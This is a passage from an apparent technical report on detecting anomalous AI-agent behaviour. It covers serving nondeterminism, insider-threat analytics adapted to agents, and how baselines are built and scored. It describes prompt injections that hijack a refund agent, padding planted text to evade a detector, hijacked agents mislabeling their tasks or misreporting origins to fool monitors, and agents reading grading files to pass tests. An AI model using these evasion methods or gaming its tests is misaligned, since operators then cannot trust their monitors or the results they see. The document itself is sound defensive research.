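*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on agents by giving small open-weight models 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. The researchers set the temperature to 0, fixed the random seed and sent one request at a time, which rules out batching effects. With caching off, all ten combinations of serving software, model and number format repeated every task exactly, down to the probability of each token. With caching on, 36% to 91% of tasks differed from the uncached run, depending on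 the combination.

Two runs with caching on also differed, in 9% to 78% of tasks. The differences came from what the server had stored while handling earlier requests. One serving program, llama.cpp, has a second cache that stores whole conversations. In a controlled comparison, 31 of 80 tasks differed between runs with this cache on, and only one did with it off. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the agents repeated themselves exactly. An analyst who replays a suspicious run may therefore see the agent behave differently, even with the same prompt and settings.

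Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, makes these differences more common. Many companies that host their own models use it. For one model on llama.cpp, caching changed 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights, 60% with 8-bit weights, 83% with 4-bit weights and 77% with 3-bit weights. Close calls between tokens were only about 1.2 times as common at 3 bits as at 16, but the disturbance from caching was nearly five times as large. Running the 4-bit weights through the 16-bit arithmetic reduced the share of changed tasks to 33%. The extra variation comes mainly from the arithmetic, so an update to the serving software might change an agent's spread even if the model file stays the same.

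These percentages overstate how much an agent's actions vary, because a single different token counts as a changed task. The agents failed most of the tool-use tasks with or without caching, so the researchers used math problems to check the effect on outcomes. Caching changed whether the answer was right in only 20 of 1,300 cases, and 13 of those changes were from wrong to right. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the rates on large commercial servers could be quite different.

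Operators can remove this variation, but doing so slows generation. In tests by Gond and colleagues, the serving program SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests in its normal mode. Its deterministic mode, which fixes the order of additions for the whole batch, produced 415, even though only one request needed determinism. Their own system generates tokens at normal speed, rechecks them in a fixed order and regenerates from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests never needed regenerating, and the overhead grows only with the share of traffic that needs determinism.

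Turning off caching also slows requests. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the average request took 0.87 seconds without caching and 0.29 seconds with it. Turning off only llama.cpp's second cache added just 5% to the time, which seems worthwhile for a team that wants repeatable tests. Companies that rent a model through an API usually don't have these choices because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the provider controls the serving conditions.

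### Models that no longer accept a temperature

For many current models, the question of which temperature to use no longer arises. The makers' documentation gives these rules:

| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Any value other than the default returns an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Developers should leave it out |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because these models can't turn reasoning off |
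| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Available only with reasoning turned off |

The Fable and Mythos rule comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and the GPT-6 rules come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Fu and colleagues propose using the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how much an agent will vary. That method is unavailable for GPT-6 agents with reasoning on, so a security team has to run them repeatedly to measure the spread.

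Some companies may not notice that their temperature setting has stopped working. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the OpenRouter gateway, which forwards requests to many makers' models, ignores a temperature setting for Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error. A company could have "temperature 0" in its configuration file and security documentation while the agent runs at the default temperature.

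### Effort settings

Effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, is the setting developers can still adjust on these models. It clearly changes average behavior. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 uses tools substantially more at high effort in search and coding. According to Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2, at the top effort levels that model sometimes started subagents (further agents that take on part of the job) to review its own work, while its predecessor didn't do this on the same tasks.

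It is less clear whether effort also changes the spread between runs, and neither company's guide gives figures for this. Higher effort could plausibly widen the spread, because longer runs have more chances to depart from the usual path. If an agent takes its usual option 98% of the time, going from 20 steps to 40 lowers its chance of completing its usual path from 67% to 45%. But extra reasoning could also make each choice more reliable, so a team would have to measure the effect.

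An agent's effort level can change even if no one at the company changes the setting. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2, so an agent that relies on the default moves up a level when the company switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. OpenRouter used to ignore its general effort setting for newer Claude models, but announced that it would pass the setting on to them from June 22, 2026. An agent with that setting in its code could have started to behave differently that day with no change to its prompt, model or tools.

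### Scaffolds, training, prompts and subagents

Other parts of the configuration, such as the scaffold, can matter much more than temperature. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of issues in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym at the same temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0 changed neither figure by more than half a percentage point. All three models' success rates also varied more in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, at both temperatures.

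Post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict text, changes the scores that temperature acts on. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with additional training on coding tasks. In R2E-Gym, lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the success rate by 1.6 points for Qwen3-32B and by 15.2 points for DeepSWE-preview. Part of this gap may exist because DeepSWE-preview started from a higher temperature. Even so, a team can't assume that the same temperature will affect a model and its successor in the same way.

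Prompt wording also affects the spread. Yagubyan's vaguely worded tasks produced noticeably less consistent arguments than the others. Instructions outside the system prompt may also have an effect. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files it reads while working, and that an unclear one may cause it to stop early. Anyone who can edit such a file can therefore shift the agent's baseline.

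Subagents can add more variation than anything else in the configuration. If a lead agent hands work to several subagents that act independently, the variance of the total number of tool calls is approximately:

total variance = (average number of subagents × variance of calls per subagent) + (variance of the number of subagents × average calls per subagent²)

Suppose the lead agent starts 3 subagents on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and each subagent makes 10 calls on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the total number of calls is 3 × 4 + 1 × 100 = 112, which gives a standard deviation of 10.6 calls. Halving the standard deviation of calls per subagent reduces the total's standard deviation only to 10.1, while always starting exactly 3 subagents reduces it to 3.5.

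A prompt instruction about when to delegate could narrow the spread far more than a lower temperature would, if the agent follows it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds well to such instructions. Model updates can also change how readily an agent delegates. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 started fewer subagents than Opus 4.6, and that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models.

### What to log and when to measure again

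A monitor can only separate these effects if the log includes the settings behind each run:

| What to log | When to measure the spread again |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Any change |
| Effort, and temperature where the model accepts it | Any change, including a new default |
| System prompt, instruction files and list of tools | Any change that could affect actions |
| Scaffold version and rules for subagents | Any change |
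| Serving software, number format and cache settings, for self-hosted models | Any change |
| Cached tokens, retrieved documents and tool results in each run | Not needed, but useful for explaining odd runs |

The log should record the effort and temperature values that reached the model, because a gateway may drop the ones set in the configuration file. Cached-token counts aren't always available. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, llama.cpp reported them for every request, but the tested version of vLLM, another serving program, left the field empty.

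Some changes shift a measure without affecting behavior. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the same text can now take up to 35% more tokens. In the coding studies, one standard deviation of cost was a factor of about 1.34, so the new tokenizer alone could raise the cost of every run by about one standard deviation. If token use has a similar spread and its logarithm follows a bell curve, an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would then go off on 2.3% of harmless runs instead of 0.13%. Anthropic advises customers moving to Fable 5.2 to measure cost and latency again.

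A lower temperature is also a reason to measure again, but it doesn't justify a tighter limit on its own, because the differences between customers would remain. If temperature 0 removed all of the refund agent's own variation, its combined standard deviation would fall only from 2.2 records to 2, and a limit of three standard deviations would move from 6.7 records above the mean to 6. If the mean stayed the same, the limit would drop by less than one record.

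## What carries over from insider-threat analytics for people

Most companies that monitor agents will do it by extending the UEBA software that already watches their employees. Sharad encourages this in *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post for the monitoring vendor Splunk, arguing that monitoring agents takes the same skills: choosing features, building baselines and detecting anomalies. Sarig (2026) is more doubtful in *The New Insider*, which lists four assumptions about people that fail for agents: that each has one identity, works at human speed, faces personal consequences and behaves predictably. Yet Sarig also recommends a behavioral baseline, which would be useless if agents were completely unpredictable. Both can be partly right, because some parts of UEBA software suit agents better than others.

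### From logs to a risk rating

UEBA software starts with logs of sign-ins, file openings, database queries and similar events. It assigns each event to an account and turns the events into features, which are measurements such as the number of customer records an account reads in a day or the list of databases it has ever used.

The software then compares each feature with the account's own history and with a peer group. Suppose the clerk who averages 40 records a day reads 70 on the last day of the quarter, which is two standard deviations above the clerk's mean. If the other clerks average 68 that day, the peer comparison shows that the whole office is busy.

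Each departure gets a score, and the scores add up to a risk rating. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested one way of adding them in a simulated company with 200 employees and 23 software services. The software produces a signal when an account does something new or when a volume is far from its mean. Each signal has a weight between 0 and 1, which raises the account's risk as follows:

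new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

The risk halves every six hours. The analyst gets an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that two signals support the alert or a single signal weighs at least 0.5. Suppose somebody signs in to the clerk's account from an unknown laptop (weight 0.5) and immediately reads an unusual number of records (weight 0.4). The risk rises to 0.5 and then to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the analyst gets an alert. If the reading starts six hours later, the first signal has faded to 0.25, and the risk reaches only 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55.

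A busy agent can accumulate risk in this system without doing anything wrong. Suppose an agent makes 36 evenly spaced runs a day, and each run produces one harmless signal with a weight of 0.6. The risk has little time to fade between runs, so it settles at about 0.95 after each one. Canale's remedy is to divide a signal's weight by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day its rule triggers. The weight falls to 0.6/4.6 = 0.13, and the risk settles at 0.67, just below the alert level. But this also reduces the weight of the signal from a theft that triggers the same rule.

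One of Canale's designs also passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked accounts, devices and services. In the simulation, this raised the share of attacks spanning several systems that were found from 62% to 81%, with at most ten false alarms a day. That is promising for agents, which often work in several systems during one run. However, the software doesn't pass risk through anything with more than 150 links, and an agent that serves a whole department could easily exceed that limit. The simulated company also had complete logs. On a real set of sign-in logs, Canale's pipelines found the activity of a red team (security staff who imitate attackers) only once within the same limit on false alarms.

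### Profiles of users

The statistical core of UEBA goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning assumed that people who exploit a system use it abnormally, so software could find them by comparing audit records with a profile of each user's past activity. One of the tests she proposed, the same as the clerk's, flags any value more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean.

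Denning used Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that, for any distribution, at most 1/d² of values lie more than d standard deviations from the mean. At three standard deviations, this allows up to 11% of values, compared with 0.27% for a bell curve. The guarantee is weak, but it holds even for an agent whose token use occasionally jumps thirtyfold, as long as the mean and standard deviation are accurate.

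Denning's method computes each limit from the user's own data, so a steady user gets a tight limit. It would give the agent a limit of 46 records and the clerk a limit of 85, without any special treatment for agents. An agent's limit becomes too loose when a company writes one fixed rule for everybody or estimates the spread from people and applies it to agents.

Later systems extended the idea beyond single users. The statistical part of NIDES, an intrusion detector from the research institute SRI, also learned profiles for groups, remote computers and the system as a whole. Such profiles usually adapt slowly, so they follow a person whose habits change gradually and flag abrupt changes. Harmless changes in agents, however, tend to be abrupt because they come from prompt edits and model updates. Slow drift in an agent whose configuration and mix of tasks stay the same therefore deserves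 more attention than slow drift in a person.

### Profiles of programs

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of users. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They used normal runs to build a table of which calls followed which within a short window, then counted how many combinations in a new run were missing from the table.

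The same method works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose the refund agent has two normal routes:

- Find customer, open order, issue refund, send email, close ticket
- Find customer, open order, check policy, issue refund, send email, close ticket

Looking two calls ahead gives this table:

| Call | Seen next | Seen two calls later |
|---|---|---|
| Find customer | Open order | Issue refund, check policy |
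| Open order | Issue refund, check policy | Send email, issue refund |
| Check policy | Issue refund | Send email |
| Issue refund | Send email | Close ticket |
| Send email | Close ticket | Nothing |

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the order notes, and the agent emails the order to an outsider before continuing as usual. The run is then "find customer", "open order", "send email", "issue refund", "send email", "close ticket". It contains nine combinations, five of neighboring calls and four of calls two steps apart. Four of the nine, including "send email" directly after "open order", are missing from the table, so the mismatch rate is 44%.

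The harmless prompt edit that makes the agent open a previous order too also produces mismatches. "Open order" now follows itself and appears two calls after "find customer", which makes two mismatches out of nine, or 22%. An attacker who keeps the same sequence of calls and changes only the recipient of the usual email produces no mismatches, because the table doesn't include arguments. Forrest and colleagues left arguments out on purpose, to see how well a simple definition of normal would work.

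Researchers sent 112 test messages through sendmail, a program that delivers email, to cover its normal behavior. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the table of normal behavior needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. But a forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts keep sending a message back to each other, reached 1.8% without any attacker, so a limit low enough to catch all the attacks would also flag the loop.

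Forrest and colleagues rebuilt the table for each operating system and mail configuration they tried, so their baseline was already conditional. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behavior from both artificial exercises and live use. A company can do the same with an agent by running it on test tasks before deployment and then adding traces from real work.

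### Where an agent resembles a user and where it resembles a program

Forrest and colleagues expected programs to behave consistently because a program's code is fixed and makes system calls at fixed places. Each of an agent's tool calls instead depends on the text its model has already processed, so the consistency of its call sequences has to be measured.

The agents measured so far differ in how much they vary from run to run. The office agents in Yagubyan's experiments were fairly close to programs, with a tool-sequence similarity of 0.87, although the arguments they passed to the tools varied considerably. Mehta's coding agents were closer to users, and their commands had little in common between runs.

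Outsiders can also persuade agents to do things they shouldn't, as they can people. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on applying personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) observe that attackers can subvert AI systems with covert prompts, much as they recruit human insiders. The program-based method is poorly suited to detecting this. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder using another person's account, because the programs would make their normal calls for the intruder too. A hijacked refund agent can likewise follow its usual steps on behalf of the wrong person.

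An agent with a short list of tools is a good candidate for a table of normal tool-call sequences. But its monitor also needs the kind of statistics kept on human users, such as how many records and how much money pass through those tools, and to which recipients.

### Features that carry over

Access scope, the set of systems and data an account uses, carries over to agents with little change. A refund agent that opens a payroll file for the first time deserves as much attention as a clerk who does so. Part of the work is easier for agents, because the configuration lists their tools and a fixed rule can block everything else. Such a rule helps much less when one of the tools is a command line, which can reach nearly anything the account has permission to use.

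Monitoring data volume also carries over, if the baseline is specific enough. In Canale's simulation, the standard baselines missed bulk theft that showed up in only one log. Using a separate baseline for each combination of account, database table and hour of the day found 29 of 39 cases of theft by volume. For an agent, task type will often work better than hour of the day.

Analyzing the order of actions is the idea taken most directly from Forrest and colleagues. One of Canale's detectors learns which events usually follow an account's two previous ones and flags any others. A coding agent may make all its calls through one command line, so the software first has to sort commands into meaningful types. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) does this with four letters: X for looking at something new, E for executing or changing something, V for verifying earlier work and P for planning. Rules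 assign most of the letters, but the model labels its own planning steps, so a hijacked model could mislabel them.

Coding each action as one of four letters makes long runs easy to compare, but it hides much of what a security team needs to know. A run that finds a customer, issues a refund and sends an email is coded X-E-E, and so is one that finds a customer, changes their password and emails it to a thief.

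The monitoring platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) checks the tools an agent calls against the tools it planned to use, a comparison that employee logs don't allow. Unplanned calls could reveal a malicious instruction that the agent picked up during a run. If the instruction was in the original request, however, the plan and the calls may match.

### Features that mostly don't

Working hours are a poor feature for an agent that answers requests from customers around the world. They are a better feature for an agent that starts at two every morning than for any person, because a run at noon would be very odd. The working hours of the person who assigns the agent's tasks can also be informative. If an employee never works at night, a request from that employee's account at three in the morning is suspicious even if the agent runs at all hours.

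Speed causes similar problems. Canale's simulated attacks include a multi-person approval completed within seconds, which is suspicious because people need time to read what they approve. An agent may approve routine requests that fast every time, so a rule that flags fast approvals would then produce constant false alarms.

Some monitoring products analyze typing rhythm and mouse movements to check that the person at the keyboard owns the account. An agent that works through APIs produces neither. It can sign its actions with a cryptographic key instead, but the signature proves only which key was used, not whose instructions the agent was following.

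Motive is the most important signal that doesn't carry over to AI agents. Investigators of human insiders look for grievances or money troubles, but Martin and Mercer note that AI systems don't take out grievances against their managers. Harmful acts can still be detected without a motive. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that US government definitions of insider risk rest on authorized access and harm, whether or not the insider intended the harm. Without motives to look for, however, a company loses early warning, since a grievance can become visible long before a theft.

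Testing can make up for some of this. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests of AI models in the setting where they will work. A company can give a copy of its agent a thousand staged opportunities to misbehave before the agent gets access to anything, whereas no employee would tolerate being tested that way.

### A test of transfer from employees to agents

In 2026, Rimal tested directly whether detectors built for employees work on agents. Rimal converted employee activity logs and agent traces into one shared set of features, so that the same detector could read both, and ran thirteen experiments across five domains with three detectors:

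| Detector | What makes behavior anomalous |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest | A few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from everything else |
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network trained to compress and reconstruct sequences reconstructs it badly |
| Deep clustering | It lies far from every group of similar behavior that a neural network has learned |

In Rimal's main result, an isolation forest trained on 329,000 user-days (a user-day is one employee's activity on one day) retained 97% of its detection power on agent traces. On benchmarks for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, it retained 104.8%.

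Retention appears to be the transferred detector's performance divided by that of a detector trained in the target domain. A figure above 100% would then mean that the transferred detector did better, which could happen if the detector trained in the target domain had much less data to learn from.

A ratio such as 97% retention doesn't show how good either detector is. Rimal's other results use the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If retention is a ratio of AUCs, a detector that guesses would retain 97% of the performance of a native detector with an AUC of 0.515. If the native detector's AUC were 0.90, 97% retention would mean an AUC of 0.87, which is far better than guessing.

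The AUC also doesn't depend on the alarm limit, which is what differs most between agents and people. Suppose an agent reads between 36 and 44 records on harmless days and 60 on days when a thief is using it. A detector that counts records ranks every harmful day above every harmless one, so its AUC is 1, but with the clerk's limit of 85 it never raises an alarm. Rimal's result is decent evidence for reusing features and detectors from employee monitoring, but not for reusing its alarm limits.

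Rimal also looked for blind spots and found that, on synthetic data, the detectors detected tool misuse barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52. Tool misuse is one of the agent risks cataloged by the software security nonprofit OWASP. On 500 real trajectories from a benchmark called ATBench, the AUC for the same category was between 0.81 and 0.94. Rimal attributes the low score to circular synthetic data. Whoever invents the misuse also decides which features it changes, so the score partly reflects that decision.

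Rimal still concludes that blind spots transfer along with the detectors. This is plausible for anything the shared features leave out. If those features count emails but don't record recipients, no detector that uses them will catch a changed recipient. But the tool-misuse result is no longer good evidence for this conclusion. Rimal also tested whether attackers could evade the detectors, which matters because a real attacker may adapt to the monitor.

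*Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states that a lack of realistic employee data for training limits insider-threat detectors, and uses groups of language-model agents to simulate insiders. Simulated people often vary less than real ones, so a detector trained on them might learn too narrow a range of normal human behavior.

### Borrowed and short-lived identities

A personal history is only useful if the monitor knows whose history to consult. In a white paper on its agent analytics, Exabeam sorts agents into three tiers by their autonomy and their integration with company systems:

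| Tier | Credentials | Exabeam's proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots outside the company's systems | The user's account | Watch how the user interacts with the chatbot |
| Task agents, such as Claude Code | Often several service accounts and API keys | Link the actions and trace them back to their origin |
| Digital workers | Their own account | Apply all existing UEBA rules |

Running an agent under a person's credentials can almost completely hide how little the agent's activity varies. Suppose the agent, whose daily record count has a standard deviation of 2, works under the account of the clerk, whose count has a standard deviation of 15. If the two counts are independent, the account's total has a standard deviation of √(2² + 15²), or about 15.1. An extra 20 records from the agent would be 10 standard deviations in its own log but only 1.3 in the shared account, about the same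 as for the clerk alone.

Exabeam's *What's New in New-Scale April 2026* (2026) describes unified profiles that cover people and the agents acting for them. These profiles could help an analyst trace an agent's action to the person who asked for it. They will preserve the agent's tight anomaly threshold only if the software also keeps separate statistics for each person and each agent.

Exabeam prefers that companies register agents as users in their identity systems. The existing UEBA models can then run "without modification", according to the white paper. Registration solves the attribution problem and is probably the best first step for a long-lived agent. But unmodified models include the rules about night work and hasty approvals. Exabeam concedes that registration isn't practical for every agent, especially task agents that use several credentials, and it is still developing logging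 tools for custom agents. Its account of the three tiers gives no detection rates, so there is no published evidence of how well the design works.

Registration doesn't help much with an agent that exists for 30 seconds, because its baseline still has to come from other agents doing the same job. Those are usually copies of the same model.

### Copies as a peer group

Employees make a useful peer group because they are similar but mostly fail separately. Copies of one agent share a model and a prompt, so fifty of them can start making the same mistake on the same morning, which rarely happens with fifty clerks.

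Suppose 50 copies of an agent each read an average of 40 records a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and a fault or an attack adds 8 records a day to some of them. The table shows an affected copy's average distance from its own earlier mean and from the group's mean that day. The group's spread includes the affected copies.

| Copies affected | Distance from own history | Distance from the group |
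|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 4 standard deviations | 3.4 standard deviations |
| 5 of 50 | 4 standard deviations | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 25 of 50 | 4 standard deviations | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 50 of 50 | 4 standard deviations | 0 |

The peer comparison, with a limit of three standard deviations, misses a typical affected copy even when only five of the 50 have the fault. When all 50 have it, the group's mean moves to 48 and every copy looks normal. An attacker could cause this by planting one malicious instruction in a document that all the copies read.

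Peer groups of copies are still useful. After a harmless prompt edit, every copy departs from its own history, but the group's baseline shifts the same day, so a copy that is also leaking data stands out immediately. If all the copies change together, the cause is probably something they share, so the configuration and common documents are the first places to look.

Forrest and colleagues saw the same danger in networks of identical computers, where an attack that works on one can work on all of them. They hoped that giving each site a different table of normal behavior would make it more likely that at least one site would detect the attack. For agents, a company could have a second model handle part of the same work. The two groups of agents would probably not share a fault in the model, although a poisoned document could still affect both. Comparing the groups would be less precise because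 the two models normally differ in tool and token use.

A proposed standard, *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), relies more heavily on peer groups. It describes an agent version of UEBA and is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. To stop an attacker from slowly shifting one agent's baseline, the draft requires a short-term and a long-term baseline, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days. It also describes peer groups as a reference independent of the agent's own history, but they don't provide an independent check on a fault that the whole group shares. A recognized authority must sign the list of members, which prevents an agent from joining a group under false pretenses. The signed record doesn't have to include the members' model versions, so it may not show whether the peers are copies.

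The draft does address a problem from the earlier example, in which a theft and a prompt edit both moved the agent's mean from 40 to 48. It requires agents' host systems to report deployment changes in signed records, and it treats a sudden shift without such a record as suspicious. Its examples of changes are new code, updated dependencies and a new model version. A company would have to add prompt edits, or the monitor will treat each one as a possible attack. The slow baseline would prolong the confusion, because 45 days after the edit the 90-day mean would be 44 while the 24-hour mean was 48.

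Sharif's scoring also needs improvement. Each event gets a deviation score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. If that period included one unusual but legitimate transfer of 5,000 records, a later theft of 50,000 could score no higher on volume than that transfer.

The draft's worked example is a hypothetical online shop's agent that usually pays about $40 through one payment service. After an attacker manipulates its prompt, the agent repeatedly tries to send $5,000 to a new recipient through another service. Nearly any baseline would catch this, as it would the compromised coding agent that made 200 tool calls instead of 5. A fixed spending limit would also catch the $5,000 attempts. The draft reports no detection results.

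## Building the reference for scoring a single run

Scores like Sharif's depend heavily on the reference, the set of earlier runs that a team accepts as normal. To build one, the team decides which runs belong together, picks the features to measure and collects the runs. It then needs a way to score each new run and a policy for features that never vary.

### Choosing which runs to compare

The best starting point is a set of runs of one type of task in one configuration, since pooling tasks widens the spread, as it did for the bank's agent. In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pooling. Their detector turns each run into a graph of its steps, uses neural networks to map the graph to a point, and sorts the points for normal runs into 150 groups. A new run's score is its squared distance from the center of the nearest group. With a single group instead, the detector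 caught about a third fewer anomalies at a similar false-alarm rate.

Splitting runs too finely is also a problem, because each type's reference takes longer to collect. If an agent makes 36 runs a day and the team defines 12 task types, each type gets three runs a day on average, and a reference of 300 runs takes 100 days. A team can start with a few broad types and split one only when its subtypes clearly have different averages.

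The task-type label should come from outside the agent, such as from the queue where a ticket arrived. If the agent labels its own tasks, a hijacked refund agent could call its run a "bulk export", and reading 5,000 records would then look normal.

### Choosing features

A monitor can take features from several layers of a run:

| Layer | Example for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
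| Tool calls | Number and order of calls | Misses a changed recipient |
| Arguments and results | Refund amount, text of the email | Wording varies from run to run |
| Origin of arguments | The email address came from the customer's record | Needs extra logging |
| Operating system | Files opened, hosts contacted | Needs access to the machine that runs the agent |

The first layer is the easiest to log, but it misses many attacks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors to separate harmless sessions from ones in which an attacker had altered the tools' inputs or outputs. On tasks that were new to the detectors, tool names, response lengths and a coarse encoding of the arguments gave an AUC of only about 0.64. Numerical representations of the text in the arguments and responses raised it to 0.89 or more. Some of that gain may be an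 artifact, because the harmless sessions came from eight models and the attacked ones from only one, so a text-based detector could learn to recognize that model's style.

An attacker can also set some features directly. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a detector that relied partly on the length of tool results. It caught 77% of hijacked runs, but only 3% after the researchers added 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text. They didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack the agent.

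An argument's origin can vary much less than its value. The refund agent emails a different address on almost every run, but the address should always come from the customer's record, so one that came from the order notes is suspicious. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses this kind of feature, recording whether each value came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted source such as an incoming email. The agent reports these origins, so a hijacked agent might misreport them. A monitor could check a reported origin by searching the earlier tool results for the value.

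Operating-system features are most useful for agents that work through a command line, where the tool name reveals almost nothing. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes software that runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. The software could tell runs of different tasks apart in 92.2% of comparisons, using only the commands, files and hosts. It found unrelated activity in 18% of the runs that passed all their tests, and reads of the grading files in 7%. A reference built from all successful runs would therefore have included some cheating.

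### Collecting reference runs

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises companies to collect two to four weeks of metrics for each agent. An agent that makes 36 runs a day would complete 504 to 1,008 runs in that time.

Companies can collect far more by replaying saved tasks thousands of times, before the agent goes live and again after every prompt edit.

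However, a thousand replays contain less information than a thousand live runs. Suppose, as before, that the refund agent's own variation has a standard deviation of 1 record and differences between customers add a standard deviation of 2. If the team replays 50 saved tickets 20 times each, the variance of the estimated mean is 2²/50 + 1²/1,000 = 0.081. With 1,000 different tickets, it would be (2² + 1²)/1,000 = 0.005. The 1,000 replays therefore estimate the mean only about as precisely as 5/0.081 ≈ 62 runs on different tickets.

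Replay also simplifies the agent's surroundings. A test database returns the same answer every time, while a live one changes, times out and sometimes makes the agent retry. If the agent takes a route that the original run didn't, the recording may not contain the response it needs. Customer messages in a saved conversation are fixed too, whereas a real customer would respond to what the agent just wrote. Batching and caching also differ on live servers, and tickets saved in June don't include the year-end rush.

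Replay is therefore best for measuring the agent's own variation and for comparing two versions of the agent on identical tasks. Measuring the variation that customers and live systems add requires live runs, perhaps with a person approving each action at first.

### How many runs are enough

If a behavior occurred in 1% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a team never sees the refund agent open a payroll file in 300 runs, it can be 95% confident that the agent opens one in less than about 1% of runs. For other sample sizes, the 95% bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

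Seeing all of an agent's normal behaviors takes longer. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a map of which steps can follow which, and work out how many runs it needs:

runs needed = ln(number of transitions / accepted risk of missing any) / frequency of the rarest transition

A transition here is one step followed directly by another. For one transition that appears in 1% of runs and an accepted risk of 5%, the formula again gives 300 runs. The coding agent SWE-agent had 51 transitions, and if the rarest appears in 1% of runs, the formula gives 693 runs. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but Cho and colleagues found that dependence between runs raised the number of runs needed by about 11% on average.

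Whole sequences are harder to cover than transitions, because the same few steps can combine in many ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains the Good–Turing method, which uses the share of samples that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that the next sample will be new. If 10 of 500 runs each followed a sequence that no other run followed, about 2% of future runs will follow an unseen one. A monitor that alarms on every new sequence will flag about 2% of harmless runs, or five a week at 36 runs a day. The count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance, so the true rate may be from about 1% to 3%.

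The estimate depends on which runs count as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing to text from language models and notes that treating paraphrases as different items inflates the number of items seen only once. If the refund agent's runs counted as the same only when their emails matched word for word, nearly every run would be new and the alarm would be useless.

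*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) describes an algorithm that needs far fewer runs, only 2 to 10 correct ones. It finds a structure that correct runs share and checks whether new runs follow it. A few examples may be enough to learn that the agent looks up the customer before it issues a refund. But, as with Mehta's question-answering agents, ten runs are too few to reveal every legitimate route.

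### Scoring a new run

For a count, such as records read, the simplest score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. A sequence of tool calls has no mean, so Cho and colleagues score it by how surprising each step is after the one before:

estimated probability = (times this step followed the previous one + 1) / (times any step followed the previous one + number of possible steps)

Suppose the refund agent has six tools and has opened an order 500 times. It issued a refund next 450 times and checked the policy 50 times. The surprise of a step is minus the base-2 logarithm of its estimated probability:

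| Step after "open order" | Times seen | Estimated probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | 450 | 451/506 = 89% | 0.2 |
| Check policy | 50 | 51/506 = 10% | 3.3 |
| Send email | 0 | 1/506 = 0.2% | 9.0 |

Without the added 1, the unseen email would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise, however few runs the team had collected.

Cho and colleagues average the surprise over the whole run. The odd email raises that average by about 1.5 in a run of six steps, but by only 0.15 in a run of 60. A security monitor should therefore also keep the largest surprise in the run, or an attacker could hide one bad step in a long task.

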